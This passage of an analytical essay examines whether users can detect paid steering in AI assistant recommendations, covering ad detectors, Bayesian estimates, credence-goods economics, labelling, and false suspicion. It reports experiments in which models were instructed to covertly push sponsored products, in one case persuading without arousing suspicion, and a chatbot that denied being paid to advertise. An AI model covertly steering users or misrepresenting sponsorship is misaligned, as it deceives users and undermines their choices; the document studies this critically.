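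The best detector found about 99% or more of the advertisements in every style. Two smaller detectors found around 60% of the covert, rational advertisements written by newer models, and a simple one that could run on an ordinary phone or laptop found 43%. A good detector that has seen similar examples can therefore sometimes recognise paid text easily.

But the detectors learned to recognise inserted passages. In each test, a model added a promotion to a finished answer and left the rest unchanged. A line about partner hotels in the system prompt changes which hotel the model chooses before it writes the answer, and the model then describes that hotel as it would any other. Qiu and Mei similarly note that earlier detection research covered inserted advertisements but not subtler changes of framing.

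The labels in the collection also record whether an ad was inserted, not whether anyone paid. The "ad-free" answers came from live commercial assistants, and if an operator had taken payment for one of them, the collection would still label it ad-free. Conversely, a detector may flag an answer that copies a glowing sentence about a courtyard from a hotel's website, even though nobody paid the operator. Style is evidence of promotion, but finding out whether there was a payment requires further investigation.

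### What the user can see and compare

A user may see links, an advertising label or a list of saved memories along with the answer, but usually not the parts of the process that would distinguish a payment from a mistake. Some developer interfaces also reveal the assistant's searches. Monaco and colleagues used GPT's search record to check whether a brand's name appeared in the first query, which the model writes before it has received any web results. If an assistant's first search already named the noisy hotel in Santa Fe, the preference can't have come from the pages it went on to read. It could still have come from travel articles in the training data, from paid fine-tuning or from a line in the system prompt.

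Qiu and Mei observe that even users who recognise a promotion woven into an answer cannot easily discount it, because they do not know which product or comparison would otherwise have been there. Asking again does not settle the question, because a hotel that disappears on the second attempt may have disappeared by chance. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) found that when researchers repeated the same query, ChatGPT's product recommendations had a mean overlap of only 0.178, where 1 means identical. The repeated answers differed from each other about as much as they differed from Google's AI Overviews.

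Rewording the question or switching to a rival assistant changes the answer further. Two other studies measured overlap as the number of brands on both lists divided by the number on either. Repeating a prompt to the same model on the same day gave an overlap of 0.50 to 0.61, much steadier than ChatGPT's result, so the amount of noise depends heavily on the set-up. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) found that cosmetic rewording lowered the overlap to 0.288. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) found an overlap of about 0.35 between two providers. Disagreement between two assistants is therefore normal and does not show that one of them has a sponsor.

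Users can sometimes protect themselves without knowing the cause of a bad answer. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that adding a short request removed the effect of sponsorship on recommendations in all twelve models tested, although it treats harmful sponsored products as an exception. But if the recommendation changes after such a request, the user still can't tell whether the assistant dropped a sponsor's product or corrected an ordinary mistake.

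### How suspicious one bad pick should make a user

A bad recommendation is some evidence of payment if paid assistants make bad recommendations more often than unpaid ones. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the amount by which a bad recommendation raises the probability of payment. The numbers in this example are invented because nobody outside the companies knows the real ones.

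Suppose there is a 5% chance that somebody has paid to steer a recommendation. The assistant makes a bad pick 10% of the time through error when nobody has paid, and 40% of the time when somebody has. Out of 10,000 recommendations, 500 are steered and 9,500 are not. The steered ones include 200 bad picks and the others 950. A user who receives a bad pick is therefore looking at one of 1,150, of which 200 involve payment:

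200 / (200 + 950) ≈ 17%

Seeing the bad pick more than triples the probability that the recommendation was paid for, but an honest error is still about five times as likely because unpaid recommendations are much more common.

Now suppose there are ten brands, the user knows which single brand could be paying, and the bad pick favours that brand. If errors fall evenly across the brands, 95 of the 950 unpaid bad picks favour it. If payment always pushes towards the payer, all 200 paid bad picks favour it too. The chance that the pick was paid for is now 200 / (200 + 95), or about 68%, although the answer's text has not changed.

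The result depends on the starting probability, although knowing the payer makes a large difference at each level shown here.

| Chance of payment beforehand | After a bad pick | After a bad pick that favours the only possible payer |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 29% |
| 5% | 17% | 68% |
| 20% | 50% | 91% |

Knowing who pays can therefore matter more than studying the answer. In this example, that knowledge raises the odds of payment tenfold. A phrase in the answer would raise them as much only if it were ten times as common in paid bad picks as in unpaid ones.

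The 68% figure assumes that errors fall evenly across brands, but assistants lean towards popular ones. If the payer is a market leader that attracts 1.4 to 2.8 times its even share of mistakes, a range borrowed from Monaco and colleagues, the figure drops to between 60% and 43%. Knowing the payers also helps less when there are many of them. If any five of the ten brands might be paying, a bad pick that favours one of the five raises the chance of paid influence to only about 30%. A register of payers would need to record who paid for what, since a bare list of ChatGPT's advertisers could include most of the brands in a category.

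### What repetition buys

Only repeated queries can separate a pattern in AI answers from chance variation. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a proposed protocol for checking which brands assistants recommend, notes that one query may return five brands or fifteen. Answers vary somewhat even at the setting meant to make a model choose its most probable token every time, because of details in how the hardware does arithmetic. The protocol's review of earlier research found no guidance on how many queries are enough.

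For the simplest comparison, standard statistics supplies an answer. Suppose an auditor has one group of answers that may be paid and another that is certainly free of payment, and counts how often each names the noisy hotel. The number of answers needed in each group is roughly

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 reflects a significance level of 5%, which means that the auditor accepts a 5% risk of announcing a difference when there is none. The 0.84 reflects a power of 80%, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size if it exists.

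If payment raises the hotel's rate from 20% to 27%, the auditor needs about 575 answers in each group. If it raises the rate from 20% to 61%, 22 in each group are enough. A shift as large as the one in the drug test, from 35% to 47.6%, takes about 240 in each. Subtle steering therefore takes many answers to detect. A researcher who can automate the questions could collect that many, but a traveller choosing a hotel won't. The figures assume that the answers are independent and that the groups differ only in payment, so the auditor has to use the same wording, model version and time period for both.

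A larger sample cannot replace the second group. Asking about Santa Fe ten thousand times may establish that the hotel appears in 27% of answers, but not whether the figure would have been 20% or 27% without a deal. Researchers can build both groups when they add the commercial material themselves, which is why the drug test could measure an effect. Such a test shows how payment would affect a model, but not whether an operator has accepted any.

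For a live assistant, normally only the operator can supply answers known to be free of payment. OpenAI's ad-free plans and its opt-out for Free users appear to provide such answers. Comparing users with and without ads would be a reasonable test of whether the visible advertising affects the answers. But an operator secretly selling influence through the system prompt might leave the paid instruction in place for everyone, and the two groups would then look the same. The plans may also differ in other ways that change answers. In both cases, an outsider relies on the operator to say what the comparison group contains.

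### Credence goods

Economists have long studied a similar problem with mechanics and doctors. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the idea of credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot judge even after use. It extended an earlier distinction between qualities buyers can check before a purchase and those they discover afterwards. A hotel recommendation involves all three. The user can check the price before booking and will learn about the traffic on the first night, but may never find out that the answer left out a better hotel, let alone why.

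*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) opens with the familiar advice to ask for the old part when a mechanic says it needs replacing. The customer can then confirm that the mechanic changed it and, with enough knowledge, see whether it was broken. Without the part, a customer whose car runs again can't tell whether the repair was necessary. The paper also cites a Swiss study which found that the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. Physicians may differ from other patients in other ways, but the comparison is informative because they are harder to mislead. A patient could not have discovered this pattern from a single operation.

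In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, competition can keep experts honest under certain conditions. One is that either customers can verify which treatment they received or the expert is liable for an inadequate one. Honesty then depends largely on prices, because a mechanic who earns the same margin on a small repair as on a large one has no reason to recommend the wrong one. With a paid recommendation, the relevant price is what the hotel pays the operator, which the user doesn't see.

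Simulations suggest that customers may not trust experts even when prices remove the incentive to cheat. In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), language models played both experts and customers. The customers assumed that experts would cheat them unless something explicitly rewarded honesty, and they avoided even an expert whose equal margins gave it no reason to cheat. The experts' behavior mostly, but not always, justified this distrust.

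### What a denial is worth

An operator's denial that anyone paid is evidence only to the extent that honest operators are more likely to issue it than dishonest ones. For the user who got a bad pick, the chance of payment was 17.4%. If all honest operators and 95% of dishonest ones would deny payment, a denial lowers that chance to 16.7%. A refusal to deny it would be far more informative, because only dishonest operators refuse in this example.

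None of this suggests that OpenAI's denials are false, but we would expect the same denials if they were. A detailed denial is somewhat better evidence than a general promise, because employees, courts and journalists would have more to contradict if it were false. In October, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) gave a fairly specific account, in which the advertising services, models and code are separate from the system that writes the replies, and an advertising outage does not delay an answer. Even if this is accurate, it doesn't rule out every route for paid influence, because the answering model's own instructions could still contain a sponsor's line.

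Concern for reputation deters lying only if exposure is likely enough. An operator that would lose $1 billion from exposure has a financial reason to refuse a secret $10 million deal only if the chance of exposure is above 1%. That chance may be low when users can't detect paid influence and outsiders have no baseline for comparison, although any of the people who negotiate or carry out the deal could reveal it.

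Remedies for credence goods suggest ways to make a false denial costly. Warranties make the expert pay for bad work, and separating doctors from pharmacies removes the profit from prescribing too much. An operator could accept a contractual penalty for undisclosed payments and let an independent inspector see its commercial agreements and the instructions its models receive, much as a mechanic hands over the old part. This would cost an honest operator little, but a dishonest one would risk the penalty each time it denied a deal. If these terms left only one in five dishonest operators willing to issue the denial, the same denial would lower the user's estimate from 17% to about 4%.

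## Whether people notice paid steering, with and without a label

An operator that takes money for recommendations could label the paid ones. Operators with advertising already label the ad boxes around their answers. A label on the recommendation itself would show users that it was paid for, which they can't learn from the wording. But labels help only people who notice and understand them. Without a label, people have to recognise paid steering by themselves.

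People can miss paid influence in an AI answer or suspect it where there is none. Two experiments with assistants that researchers had set up to promote products show how often people miss the influence.

### Choosing an e-book

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books in the United States to choose one from an online catalogue. They ran one experiment in January 2026 and another in February, and preregistered both, which means that they filed their predictions and planned analyses in advance. The catalogue contained 5,495 real Kindle titles with an average price of $7.40, and participants expected to receive the book they chose. (The researchers later found that they could not send the books and paid out the price instead, but neither side knew this during the experiments.)

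Some participants used an ordinary search page. The rest described what they wanted to a chat assistant, which ran on one of five models: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3 235b, Gemini 3 Pro or DeepSeek v3.2. The assistant retrieved the five closest matches and showed them in a row. Software marked a random fifth of all the books as sponsored, although no publisher had paid.

Because the sponsored books were marked at random, people would choose one about 20% of the time if promotion had no effect. Any reliable excess over 20% comes from the promotion. Outsiders who study a live assistant lack this baseline.

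The researchers compared five conditions. In search placement, sponsored books took the top two of the ten places on each results page. In chat placement, the sponsored book came first in the row, and every book kept its neutral catalogue description. In the other three conditions, the researchers told the model to write its own description of each book and push the sponsored one. For unlabelled persuasion, they told it to push hard and never mention the sponsorship. Labelled persuasion kept the hard push, but participants read a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and those products were marked "Sponsored". For concealed persuasion, the researchers told the model to persuade without arousing suspicion, for example by keeping all the descriptions to a similar length.

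| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Detection score | Change in share keeping their book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Unlabelled persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | −5.2 points |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | −5.2 points |

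The chat format alone had little effect. The rate for search placement was consistent with the 20% expected by chance, and the rate for chat placement was not significantly higher. Instructing the models to persuade raised the chat placement rate by 34.4 percentage points. The five models did not differ significantly from one another in any condition, so the effect doesn't depend on one company's product.

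Salvi and colleagues also examined how the models steered people. The models almost always used superlatives and emotional language for sponsored books, and hardly ever for other books. This praise was so common that it could not explain why only some participants chose the sponsored book. Three other features were associated with that choice: caveats about the alternatives, flat descriptions of them, and remarks connecting the sponsored book with the reader's own tastes. These features may not have caused the choice, because each model adapted its tactics to the conversation. Demonstrably false praise was rare. A model might steer a traveller in Santa Fe in the same way, without making any claim a fact-checker could correct, by spending a paragraph on the sponsored hotel's courtyard and calling the quieter hotel "basic".

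With concealment, the models used most of these tactics less, and the share of people choosing a sponsored book fell by 20.5 points. That share was still 13.8 points higher than with chat placement, while the share who reported bias was statistically indistinguishable from that in the two placement conditions. An operator that cared more about secrecy than sales could therefore keep much of the effect while attracting hardly any extra suspicion.

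The setting was artificial. Participants made one low-stakes choice in a single session, and the researchers had asked them not to look the books up elsewhere. In both conditions that hid the sponsorship, the instructions told the model that participants had consented to deception. A model not told this might be less willing to cooperate, so the experiment is better evidence of how these models can influence shoppers than of how readily they would do so in a real shop.

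### After the debriefing

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between conditions. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models had produced genuine conviction, since people stood by the books they had been steered towards.

A simpler explanation is that people had little reason to regret choosing the sponsored book. It was picked at random from five close matches in a catalogue of readers' favourites, so on average it suited the reader as well as the other four did. The result therefore provides little evidence about assistants that steer people towards a worse product, such as a noisy hotel.

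The researchers then revealed the purpose of the experiment, identified the sponsored books and offered the same choice again. In the unlabelled persuasion condition, 26 of the roughly 152 people who had first kept their book (about one in six) now gave it up for the dollar, and five switched the other way. In the search condition, 10 of about 133 gave up theirs. Salvi and colleagues had predicted no change. They suggest that people's trust in a conversation may be especially fragile once they learn of a commercial motive.

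Most people kept their book even then. But the minority who switched gave up a book they had preferred a few minutes earlier, which is decent evidence that the promotion mattered to them.

### What the detection score measures

After the shopping task, participants reported in a survey whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes picked the books they thought were favoured from a list of all the books they had seen. The detection score is the share of the picked books that were sponsored, so a person who picked two books, one of them sponsored, scored 50%. Anyone who reported no bias scored zero.

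The score therefore combines noticing with naming. In the unlabelled persuasion condition, 22.3% of participants reported bias, and 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored:

0.223 × 0.801 ≈ 0.179

The 17.9% in the table is low almost entirely because 78% of people noticed nothing. Those who noticed the steering could usually say what the assistant was steering them towards.

Scoring "no bias" as zero matters most where there were labels. A participant who read the warning, saw every label and thought the assistant was open about its promotions could sensibly answer that the recommendations were not biased, and would score zero. The survey did not ask whether people saw the labels, so the 35.1% is not the share who did. Salvi and colleagues similarly suspect that participants registered the labels but did not use them when they judged the assistant.

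The experiment also cannot measure how many people would falsely suspect an impartial assistant of bias, because every condition included promotion. Among the placement conditions, the search condition gives a hint, since only 24.4% of the books that people named there were sponsored, barely more than the 20% expected from random guessing. Most of these people had apparently noticed something other than the promotion, or were guessing.

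This gap limits what a user can conclude from a feeling of being steered. Suppose 10.7% of users would complain of bias in an impartial assistant, the same share as in the chat placement condition. The rate for unlabelled persuasion, 22.3%, is only about twice that. If the initial chance of payment is 5%, a user's impression of bias would raise it to about 10%, and noticing nothing would lower it only to a little over 4%.

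### Products inside ordinary answers

For *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that looked like ChatGPT. They had 179 people in the United States use it for about half an hour, supposedly to study its personality, on everyday tasks such as planning a weekend away or drafting a cover letter. Roughly a third received ordinary answers, a third received answers with unlabelled advertisements, and a third received answers with labelled ones. Half of each group used GPT-4o and half used the weaker GPT-3.5, so about 30 people used each combination of model and answer type.

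In the versions with advertisements, software identified the topic of the conversation and chose a related product at random. It also guessed a profile of the user from the chat, including age, occupation and personality. The model had instructions to mention the product subtly and favourably, include its web address, and tailor the promotion to the profile. Someone who asked for an exercise and diet plan might get one that mentioned a calorie-counting app. On average, products came up 7.87 times in a conversation.

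Between 67% and 88% of participants in the groups with advertisements noticed products or brands in the answers, but far fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant "did notice coursera and linkedIn but never felt it was sponsored", and assumed that the chatbot had mentioned them because they were popular and trustworthy. This guess was wrong but reasonable, since Monaco and colleagues found that assistants favour popular brands even without payment.

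The same example shows the limits of the advice researchers can give. Tang and Shin (2026), in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, suggest asking whether a brand is widely known, because an obscure one is more likely to be an advertisement. The participant who saw Coursera did roughly that. But well-known companies also advertise, and an answer may include an independent inn on its merits. Tang and Shin also recommend watching for an abrupt change of tone. That would catch clumsy insertions, such as a passage about the design tool Canva that the chatbot put into a teacher's cover letter, but it is unlikely to catch a hotel recommendation that reads like any other.

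When Tang and colleagues asked participants whether they could tell if a chatbot had instructions to advertise, 35% said yes and 35% said no. The remaining 30% said it depended on the circumstances, such as whether they had asked for a recommendation.

### Ratings before and after people knew

Participants rated the chatbot before any survey question mentioned advertising. GPT-4o with unlabelled advertisements scored higher than every other version, including GPT-4o without advertisements, on helpfulness, credibility, relevance and convincingness. Some participants mistook the advertisers' links for references, and one thought the chatbot "seemed to pull information from credible sources". GPT-4o scored lower on every scale when the advertisements were labelled, but still higher than the version without advertisements on helpfulness and credibility. GPT-3.5's product suggestions irritated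 more participants than GPT-4o's did.

These comparisons are fragile because the groups were small and some of the scales were unreliable. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how closely answers to the questions in a scale correlate, was 0.32 for convincingness and 0.42 for neutrality; researchers usually want at least 0.7. In the written answers, the groups differed clearly in how they felt about the products the chatbot had mentioned, but not significantly in whether they trusted it. The safest conclusion is that unlabelled advertising did not make the GPT-4o chatbot noticeably less appealing, so user satisfaction may be a poor way to detect paid influence.

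Participants became more negative once the survey raised the subject of advertising. They called the practice manipulative, intrusive or biased, and some who discovered the label felt tricked. In the advertising groups, 71% of participants viewed chatbot advertising negatively, but so did 58% of those who had seen no advertisements. Participants did not fill in the rating scales again, so the study did not measure how far their opinion of the chatbot itself fell.

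The group without advertisements could have shown how often people wrongly suspect advertising, a gap that Salvi and colleagues left. Its members, like everyone else, rated the statement "I felt like the chatbot was advertising or marketing content to me", but the written results do not give their answers separately.

### From seeing a label to making a better choice

A label protects someone only if four steps succeed, and each can fail separately. The person has to see the label, understand that somebody paid, connect the payment with the advice, and reduce the weight they give the advice by the right amount.

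Whether people see the label is the easiest thing to test. Tang and colleagues put a small blue link reading "Sponsored" at the bottom right of each answer that contained an advertisement. Of the participants who had it on their screens, 27 noticed it, four clicked on it and 29 did neither. *Ads That Talk Back*, a set of slides by Tang, Sun and colleagues on the US Federal Trade Commission's website, gives the share who noticed as 51.7%. The number who clicked ranges from two to four across accounts, so very few participants reached the explanation behind the link, which listed the advertised products and the profile that the software had built.

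In *Going Native* (2016), Wojdynski and Evans studied native advertisements, which imitate the articles around them. More readers recognised the advertisement when the label was in the middle or at the bottom of the page than at the top, and when it used the word "advertising" or "sponsored" instead of something vaguer. Eye-tracking suggested that position mattered because it affected whether people looked at the label. These results come from a news page and don't transfer directly to a conversation. They do make it likely that small design choices, such as OpenAI's move of its label from the left of the advertisement to the right, affect how many people see the label, but they don't show whether that move increased or reduced the number.

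Salvi and colleagues told participants about the promotion in advance and put the label beside the book, but more than half still chose a sponsored title, so poor visibility can't be the whole problem.

Some participants may not have fully understood the label. In an online shop, "Sponsored" usually means that a seller has paid for a position in the list. Here, it also meant that the model had been instructed to make the sponsored book sound better than the other four. A participant who knew the word only from ordinary shopping would have missed these instructions, which had most of the effect. The models sometimes made the confusion worse by presenting sponsorship as a sign of quality. In Tang's experiment, the label applied to a whole answer, so even an attentive reader had to guess which sentence somebody had paid for.

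Salvi and colleagues favour the explanation that people may understand that a product is sponsored and still treat the argument for it as independent advice. They point out that the debriefing changed about as many minds in the labelled condition as in the unlabelled one. If the labels had already made people see the descriptions as sales talk, the debriefing should have changed fewer minds in the labelled condition. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because the debriefing described an experiment on manipulation by AI, and that alone may have put people off.

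A label on the sponsored book also leaves the other books unmarked. The models steered readers partly by adding caveats to the alternatives and describing them without enthusiasm, and a reader who ignored all the praise for the labelled book would still have been influenced by those caveats. To correct for this, a reader has to realise that payment for one product can change what the assistant writes about its competitors.

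The last step, discounting by the right amount, is difficult even for people who fully understand the promotion. They have to get back to the choice they would have made without it. In the e-book experiment, this meant choosing a sponsored title about 20% of the time. A reader who refused every sponsored book would have overcorrected and ruled out a fifth of a good selection. Outside the experiment, users don't know the baseline, so they have to guess how much of a hotel recommendation is due to payment and how much to the hotel's merits.

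In an experiment reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), volunteers estimated the value of the coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the volunteer's estimate was accurate, and others when it was high. Volunteers who learned that their adviser profited from a high estimate discounted the advice, but too little. Advisers also exaggerated more when their interest was disclosed, which made the problem worse. Cain and colleagues suggest that disclosure made advisers feel entitled to exaggerate, and also gave them a reason to, since they expected volunteers to discount their advice.

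The e-book experiment did not replicate this second effect. The models used nearly the same tactics with labels as without, as expected given their nearly identical instructions. But if labels reduced sales, operators might cause the effect themselves by instructing the assistant to be pushier.

### How much the labels changed

Labels and a warning together lowered the share choosing a sponsored book from 61.2% to 55.5%, a drop of 5.7 points, or about a sixth of the 34.4 points that persuasion had added. The difference was not statistically significant, and the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 15.2 points to an increase of 3.8. The labels and warning may have removed nearly half of the effect of persuasion or none of it, so the result does not show that they had no effect. The unlabelled group took part in January and the labelled group in February, so any difference between the two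 sets of recruits would also affect the comparison.

A small overall effect can arise even if no single step fails badly. Suppose that 52% of people see a label, about the share in Tang's experiment, and give the other steps invented values: 80% of those people understand it, 60% of those connect it with the advice, and these last remove half of the influence on their choice. The label then removes

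0.52 × 0.80 × 0.60 × 0.50 ≈ 0.12

or 12% of the effect. Applied to the 34.4 points in the e-book experiment, this is a reduction of about 4 points. If everyone saw the label and nothing else changed, the reduction would be about 8 points. Making labels bigger would be worthwhile under these assumptions, but most of the influence would survive.

### The case for keeping labels

In both experiments the advertisement was part of the advice, and in the e-book experiment the model was instructed to sell. Neither tested what OpenAI describes as the ordinary format in ChatGPT, a labelled box below an answer that the advertiser has not influenced. In that format the label only has to identify the box as an advertisement, because the answer contains no paid influence to discount. The experiments therefore don't show that ChatGPT's labels fail, but they suggest that labels would be a poor substitute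 for keeping advertisements out of answers if an operator began selling influence over the answers themselves.

Labels raised the share of participants who reported bias from 22.3% to 39.9%, and those who reported it named the right books 87.3% of the time. Knowing about paid recommendations is useful to someone who objects to them on principle, whether or not the average shopper chooses a different book.

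Better design could also help. Tang and colleagues copied the style of existing search ads for their label and did not try to find the best one. Participants mostly ignored the label and talked to the chatbot instead. About 18 people asked the chatbot about the ads or told it to stop, with requests such as "remove the portion about nike, please." This is a good reason to build controls into the conversation, as Tang and colleagues propose, so that users can ask why a product appeared, see which passages a sponsor influenced, and turn the promotions down.

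But such controls depend on truthful answers. One participant asked whether the chatbot was being paid to advertise, and it said no. The participant later complained that it had tried to mislead with something "technically true". It would be safer to have separate software, instead of the model, generate the explanation from the advertising records and highlight the passages written while a sponsor's instruction was in force. Highlighting would still work best for inserted sentences. If the payment changed which hotel the model chose, the whole answer would need highlighting, including the parts about the hotels it rejected.

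Research on these alternatives is at an early stage. *LLMAdBench* (2026) keeps the underlying answer fixed, varies the position of the advertisement and collects people's preferences between the versions under two disclosure conditions. This separates the effect of position from the effect of answer quality, which earlier comparisons often mixed up. But preference is an unreliable guide to label design. An advertisement at the beginning is easy to notice and delays the answer, so users might well prefer a version that makes it less noticeable. Unlabelled advertisements also got better ratings than labelled ones in Tang's experiment, which suggests the same problem.

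Operators also have an incentive to use labels that people miss. *Going Native* found that readers who recognised an advertisement generally judged it more harshly, and one participant who saw Tang's label wrote "I would not use this chatbot". If an operator tests several labels and keeps the one that draws the fewest complaints, it could end up choosing the label that the fewest people see. A better test would separately measure whether people saw the label, what they thought it meant and which product they chose, and would include an assistant that promotes nothing.

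Labels also serve people other than the user. A label commits the operator to a public statement about who paid for what, which regulators, journalists or competitors can compare with contracts and payment records. If an operator labels only some paid recommendations, an investigator can ask why the others were left unlabelled. Researchers can collect labelled advertisements to learn which hotels are paying, then check whether the assistant also favours those hotels in answers without a label. These checks work even if travellers don't notice the labels, but they require the operator to have labelled something, and an operator that sells recommendations secretly has no reason to do so.

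## Suspicion of payment where there was none

Some users will suspect an operator of selling recommendations even if it has never sold one and so has nothing to label. This is false suspicion, which means mistaking an unpaid answer for a paid one. The opposite mistake is missed influence. Users who thought companies had paid for ChatGPT's app suggestions in December 2025 were probably showing false suspicion. Marketing researchers have studied unwarranted suspicion among shoppers for more than twenty years, but there is little research on it among people who use AI assistants.

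### How people infer a selling motive

Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, described how people learn about persuasion and use that knowledge when someone tries to sell them something. In Nielsen, Bellger and Siems's summary of the model, an agent, typically a marketer, tries to persuade a target, who actively interprets the attempt. Manika, Gregory-Smith and Papagiannidis, in *The influence of prior knowledge structures on website attitudes and behavioral intentions*, write that the target draws on knowledge of the topic, of persuasion and of the agent. The traveller to Santa Fe would draw on what they know about hotels, sales tactics and how the company behind the assistant earns its money.

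Knowledge of the agent is hard to apply to an AI answer, because the traveller first has to work out who the agent is. It could be the operator, the hotel or a marketing agency, and there may be no agent at all. People seem to apply rules from products they know better. In interviews for *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026), participants thought of the assistant as a sophisticated search engine and had the same concerns about it as about search engines. One knew that websites can pay to appear on Google and wondered whether they also paid to appear in Copilot's answers, adding "I don't know if that's even a thing". The advertising Microsoft has documented in Copilot appears in a block below the answer, so this participant suspected a practice for which there is no public evidence.

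People who know a lot about persuasion don't always use that knowledge. Campbell and Kirmani (2000), in *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, compared shoppers busy dealing with a salesperson to observers who had attention to spare. When an ulterior motive came easily to mind, both groups took it into account. When it was less obvious, the shoppers were less likely than the observers to think of it, and they judged the salesperson more sincere.

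Someone planning a trip with a chatbot is like the busy shopper, which may help explain why so few people notice subtle promotion. But what makes people think of a selling motive often has little to do with whether anyone paid for the answer they are reading. A news story about advertising in ChatGPT can make a user think of payment while reading any answer, including one from an assistant that carries no advertising. People may therefore become more suspicious without getting better at telling paid answers from unpaid ones.

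### Compliments at a sunglasses kiosk

*Christmas Clerks Beware* (Chan, 2006) reports a field experiment at the University of British Columbia that tested whether shoppers can be too suspicious. In it, 102 students bought sunglasses at a kiosk in the student union. The clerk complimented some of them before they paid, with remarks such as "They really suit you", and made the same remarks to others afterwards. A third group got friendly conversation without compliments. All the students then filled in a questionnaire that asked, among other things, how trustworthy the clerk was.

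A clerk's compliment before a purchase may be an attempt to close the sale, so it makes sense to discount it. That motive is gone once the customer has paid, but the customers still distrusted the clerk who complimented them afterwards. *Deliberative and Automatic Bases of Suspicion* (Main, Dahl and Darke, 2007), which reports four experiments, concludes that reactions to flattery were "more negative than warranted by the situation". It calls this a sinister attribution error, a term from Kramer's 1994 work on distrust.

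An earlier thesis by one of the researchers, *Consumer responses to flattery during sales transactions* (Main, 2004), found that people imagining a purchase adjusted accurately for flattery before it and too much for flattery after it. Real shoppers distinguished even less between the two and responded simply to whether the clerk had flattered them. In another field experiment, customers responded only slightly better when the clerk gave a negative opinion before the flattery, even though this could have suggested honesty.

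A little distrust after the purchase could be reasonable, since a clerk who has made a sale may still want to prevent a return or bring the customer back. The small effect of timing is a stronger sign of excessive suspicion, because the motive to flatter was surely weaker after the sale. But with 102 people in three groups, or about 34 in each if the groups were equal, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

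### Why a chatbot is not a shop assistant

In a 2003 survey that Chan cites, only 10% of consumers expressed any trust in sales agents, compared with 33% for car mechanics. By contrast, 120 of the 179 people in the chatbot experiment by Tang and colleagues tended to trust the chatbot, although most had used one that promoted products. Users of AI assistants may therefore be less likely to wrongly suspect paid influence than shoppers dealing with salespeople, at least until advertising in assistants becomes as familiar as sales talk.

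Flattery is also weaker evidence of payment when it comes from a chatbot than from a shop clerk. A clerk usually has something to gain from a compliment, but language models often flatter users because people rated flattering answers higher during training. A user who took flattery as a sign of a sales motive, as a shopper might, would suspect many answers that nobody had paid for.

The rule can also miss paid influence. In *Transparent by Design, Usable in Practice?* (2026), seven people tried a chatbot that advises on products, and one liked that it "didn't try telling me what a wonderful choice I made." That person and one other worried that a commercial version might steer them towards more expensive options. Their worry was sensible, but the lack of praise was little protection, because an operator can instruct a model to promote a product without sounding enthusiastic.

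### What people say about advertising in AI

In 2026, several companies surveyed the public about advertising in AI assistants, and most of them have a commercial interest in the subject. Ipsos' *AI skepticism is still high, and ads could hurt trust even more* reports one wave of the polling company's regular survey of Americans. Quad's *The New Rules of Retail Trust in the Age of AI* (2026) presents a Harris Poll survey. Quad sells marketing services and is one of the largest commercial printers in North America, and its report promotes printed catalogues and physical shops. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* (2026) comes from a research firm that advises companies on whether to buy such ads. Zappi's *Consumers open to AI ads, but trust and personalization risks remain* comes from a firm that sells consumer research.

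| Survey | Respondents and dates in 2026 | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos | 1,085 US adults, online, 27–28 January | Would ads in AI search results make you trust those results less? (paraphrased) | 63% agreed, 24% disagreed |
| Quad | 2,180 US adults, online, 5–7 February | "If I learned that brands were paying to influence my AI agent", would I trust those brands less? | 75% agreed |
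| Forrester | 409 adults in the US, UK and Canada, from its own online community, 6–9 February | Would you keep using free AI services if they introduced ads? (paraphrased) | 83% would |
| Zappi | 1,000 US adults who use AI assistants, May | What concerns you about ads in AI assistants? (paraphrased) | 33% feared bias towards advertisers, 28% feared that ads would be hard to tell from answers |

EMARKETER's *Most consumers say ads would undermine the trust they're placing in AI* (2026) gives the Ipsos figure a margin of error of plus or minus 3.6 percentage points. Search Engine Journal's *Trust In AI Search Could Drop With Ads, Survey Shows* (2026) breaks the 63% into 27% who agreed strongly and 36% who agreed somewhat. It also reports that the questions referred to the plans for ads in ChatGPT. Ipsos describes those plans as "paid placement in the ChatGPT responses", but any respondents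 who imagined paid text inside the answers were objecting to something OpenAI has promised not to sell.

In Quad's survey, the same share, 75%, said that such payments would reduce their trust in the AI agents. Only 36% had ever tried an AI shopping tool, so many respondents were judging tools they hardly knew. Quad's press release, *Americans say they would lose trust in AI shopping* (2026), also changed the meaning of another result. In the survey, 45% trusted an AI agent to make "a better product recommendation" than a shop employee, but the press release described this as trust in "unbiased recommendations".

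Forrester did not weight its sample to represent the three countries. Zappi describes its respondents as early adopters whose answers indicate a direction but do not forecast behaviour. The percentages from both surveys therefore apply best to people who already use assistants.

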